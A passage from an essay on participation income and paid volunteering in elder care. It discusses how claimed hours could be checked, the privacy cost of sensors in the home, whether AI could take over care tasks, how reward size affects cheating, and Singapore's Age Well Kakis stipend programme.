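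People can also use AI to cheat. It already produces fake photographs of volunteering, and it could answer a check-up call in the voice of an older neighbour. Officials could meet a random sample of people face to face, but they would again have to pay for travel and 90-minute visits. AI might help them choose which entries to check.

Sensors are harder to fool than a phone call. A microphone in the home, with software to interpret the sound, could tell whether a daughter had really helped her father wash and eat. When De Wispelaere and Stirton wrote, strict enforcement was expensive for the state as well as intrusive for families. AI could remove most of the expense, which would tempt governments to intrude more. The sound could be analysed on the device, which would report only that care had lasted two hours, but the family would still have to live with a microphone in the bathroom and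 trust whoever controlled its software.

#### If machines can give the help

AI may also do some of the work that people now earn credits for. Jiang Xinlei, the Nanjing student, taught an 82-year-old woman to call her daughter with one tap. An AI assistant could place that call when the woman asked aloud. Musk expects robots to provide health care and other services too. If he is right, volunteers might no longer be needed for meals, cleaning and transport, and the main reason to send one would be to keep someone company.

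Companionship is harder to verify than most other help. An inspector can check that a meal was delivered or a kitchen cleaned, but a conversation leaves only the word of the two people involved, and the length of a visit does not show whether anyone enjoyed it. If automation took over tasks like delivering meals and cleaning, the scheme would be left crediting the help that is hardest to check.

A large scheme might also run out of people who want visitors. If 50 million people each spent 10 hours a week visiting 20 million lonely people, each lonely person would have to accept 25 hours of visits a week. Study, family care and environmental work would absorb some of the time. Massó argues that social needs are not scarce, but a person who needs care may not want a particular visitor. Some Chinese students already cannot find enough volunteering places.

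### Paying for a living or for extras

The amount at stake changes how people behave. Two schemes could both pay $1,000 a month to someone who contributes 10 hours a week, with one making the whole sum conditional on contributing and the other following Hiilamo by guaranteeing $800 and adding $200 for contributing.

| | All $1,000 conditional | $800 guaranteed, $200 conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for each hour contributed | About $23 | About $4.60 |
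| Income after a failed audit | Nothing | $800 a month |
| Gain from inventing a year's hours | $12,000 | $2,400 |

People who dislike the work and would cheat for $23 an hour might not bother for $4.60. Many of them would not do the work for that amount either, so the top-up would bring in fewer reluctant carers. It would suit a society that wanted to thank people for contributing, but not one that needed millions of them to do unpleasant work. If AI does most of that work, the case for the smaller reward is stronger.

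A smaller reward also protects the relationship between helper and recipient. If a helper's rent depends on a visit, the older person who confirms it could demand extra cleaning before tapping "confirm". An older person who wants to be alone may feel obliged to accept the visit, because refusing would cost the helper money. If only a bus pass or a concert ticket depends on it, either can end the arrangement.

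Rewarding contribution with honours lowers the financial stakes further, but status could matter more if people no longer got it from careers. A star that is only a pleasant extra for someone with a job might become an unemployed person's main public mark of respect. Ranks would then need better safeguards against excluding people who are ill or short of time, and perhaps checks as careful as those for money.

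#### Singapore's paid volunteers

Singapore is expanding Age Well Kakis ("kaki" is local slang for a friend or companion), a volunteer programme with small payments. Yap (2026), in *Up to 700,000 volunteer opportunities for seniors to help seniors; stipend provided*, reported on 30 October that the government would match volunteers aged 50 and over with tasks in places such as nursing homes and centres for older people. They might accompany someone to a medical appointment, deliver meals or help plan activities. They will receive a basic stipend in cash or vouchers, and the programme is funded until 31 July 2028. Unlike the Eldersave time bank proposed by a Singapore think tank, it does not commit the state to providing hours of care decades later.

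The health ministry expects about 16,500 people to take up as many as 700,000 opportunities over two years, or up to about 42 each. The tasks should be short, and if each takes an hour, the average volunteer will give up to about 42 hours. Under the ten-hour rule for a participation income, a volunteer would have to give 1,040 hours over the same period.

Yap does not give the size of the stipend, but a related scheme pays volunteers aged 50 and over only S$2 for each task, such as packing groceries or restocking a community fridge, according to the People's Association's *PA to Expand “Neighbourhood Kakis” Initiative to Keep Seniors Active* (2026). More than 1,400 people have signed up since 2024 and completed over 30,000 tasks, so the average volunteer has done about 21 tasks and earned about S$43. At that rate, 700,000 tasks would cost S$1.4 million.

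With so little to gain, hardly anyone has a reason to invent a task, and nursing home staff can see who has turned up. Organisations may have a stronger motive, because the ministry and the Agency for Integrated Care will fund them to match people with tasks. If that funding rises with the number of tasks, an organisation could gain by reporting too many. Auditing a few hundred centres would be much easier than auditing 16,500 people.

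The government wants volunteers to benefit from helping too. In a 2024 speech, the health minister, Ong Ye Kung, told care organisations that the main purpose of an earlier programme for older volunteers was to give them a sense of self-worth, and that it was not meant to solve the organisations' staffing problem, though it might help (Ong 2024, *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*). Tan Kiat How, who announced Age Well Kakis, described delivering a meal as a chance to check on a neighbour. A machine could deliver the meal, but that would not give the volunteer a sense of self-worth. Somebody who falsely claims S$2 costs the state very little and, if the volunteer's wellbeing is the purpose, misses most of the benefit.
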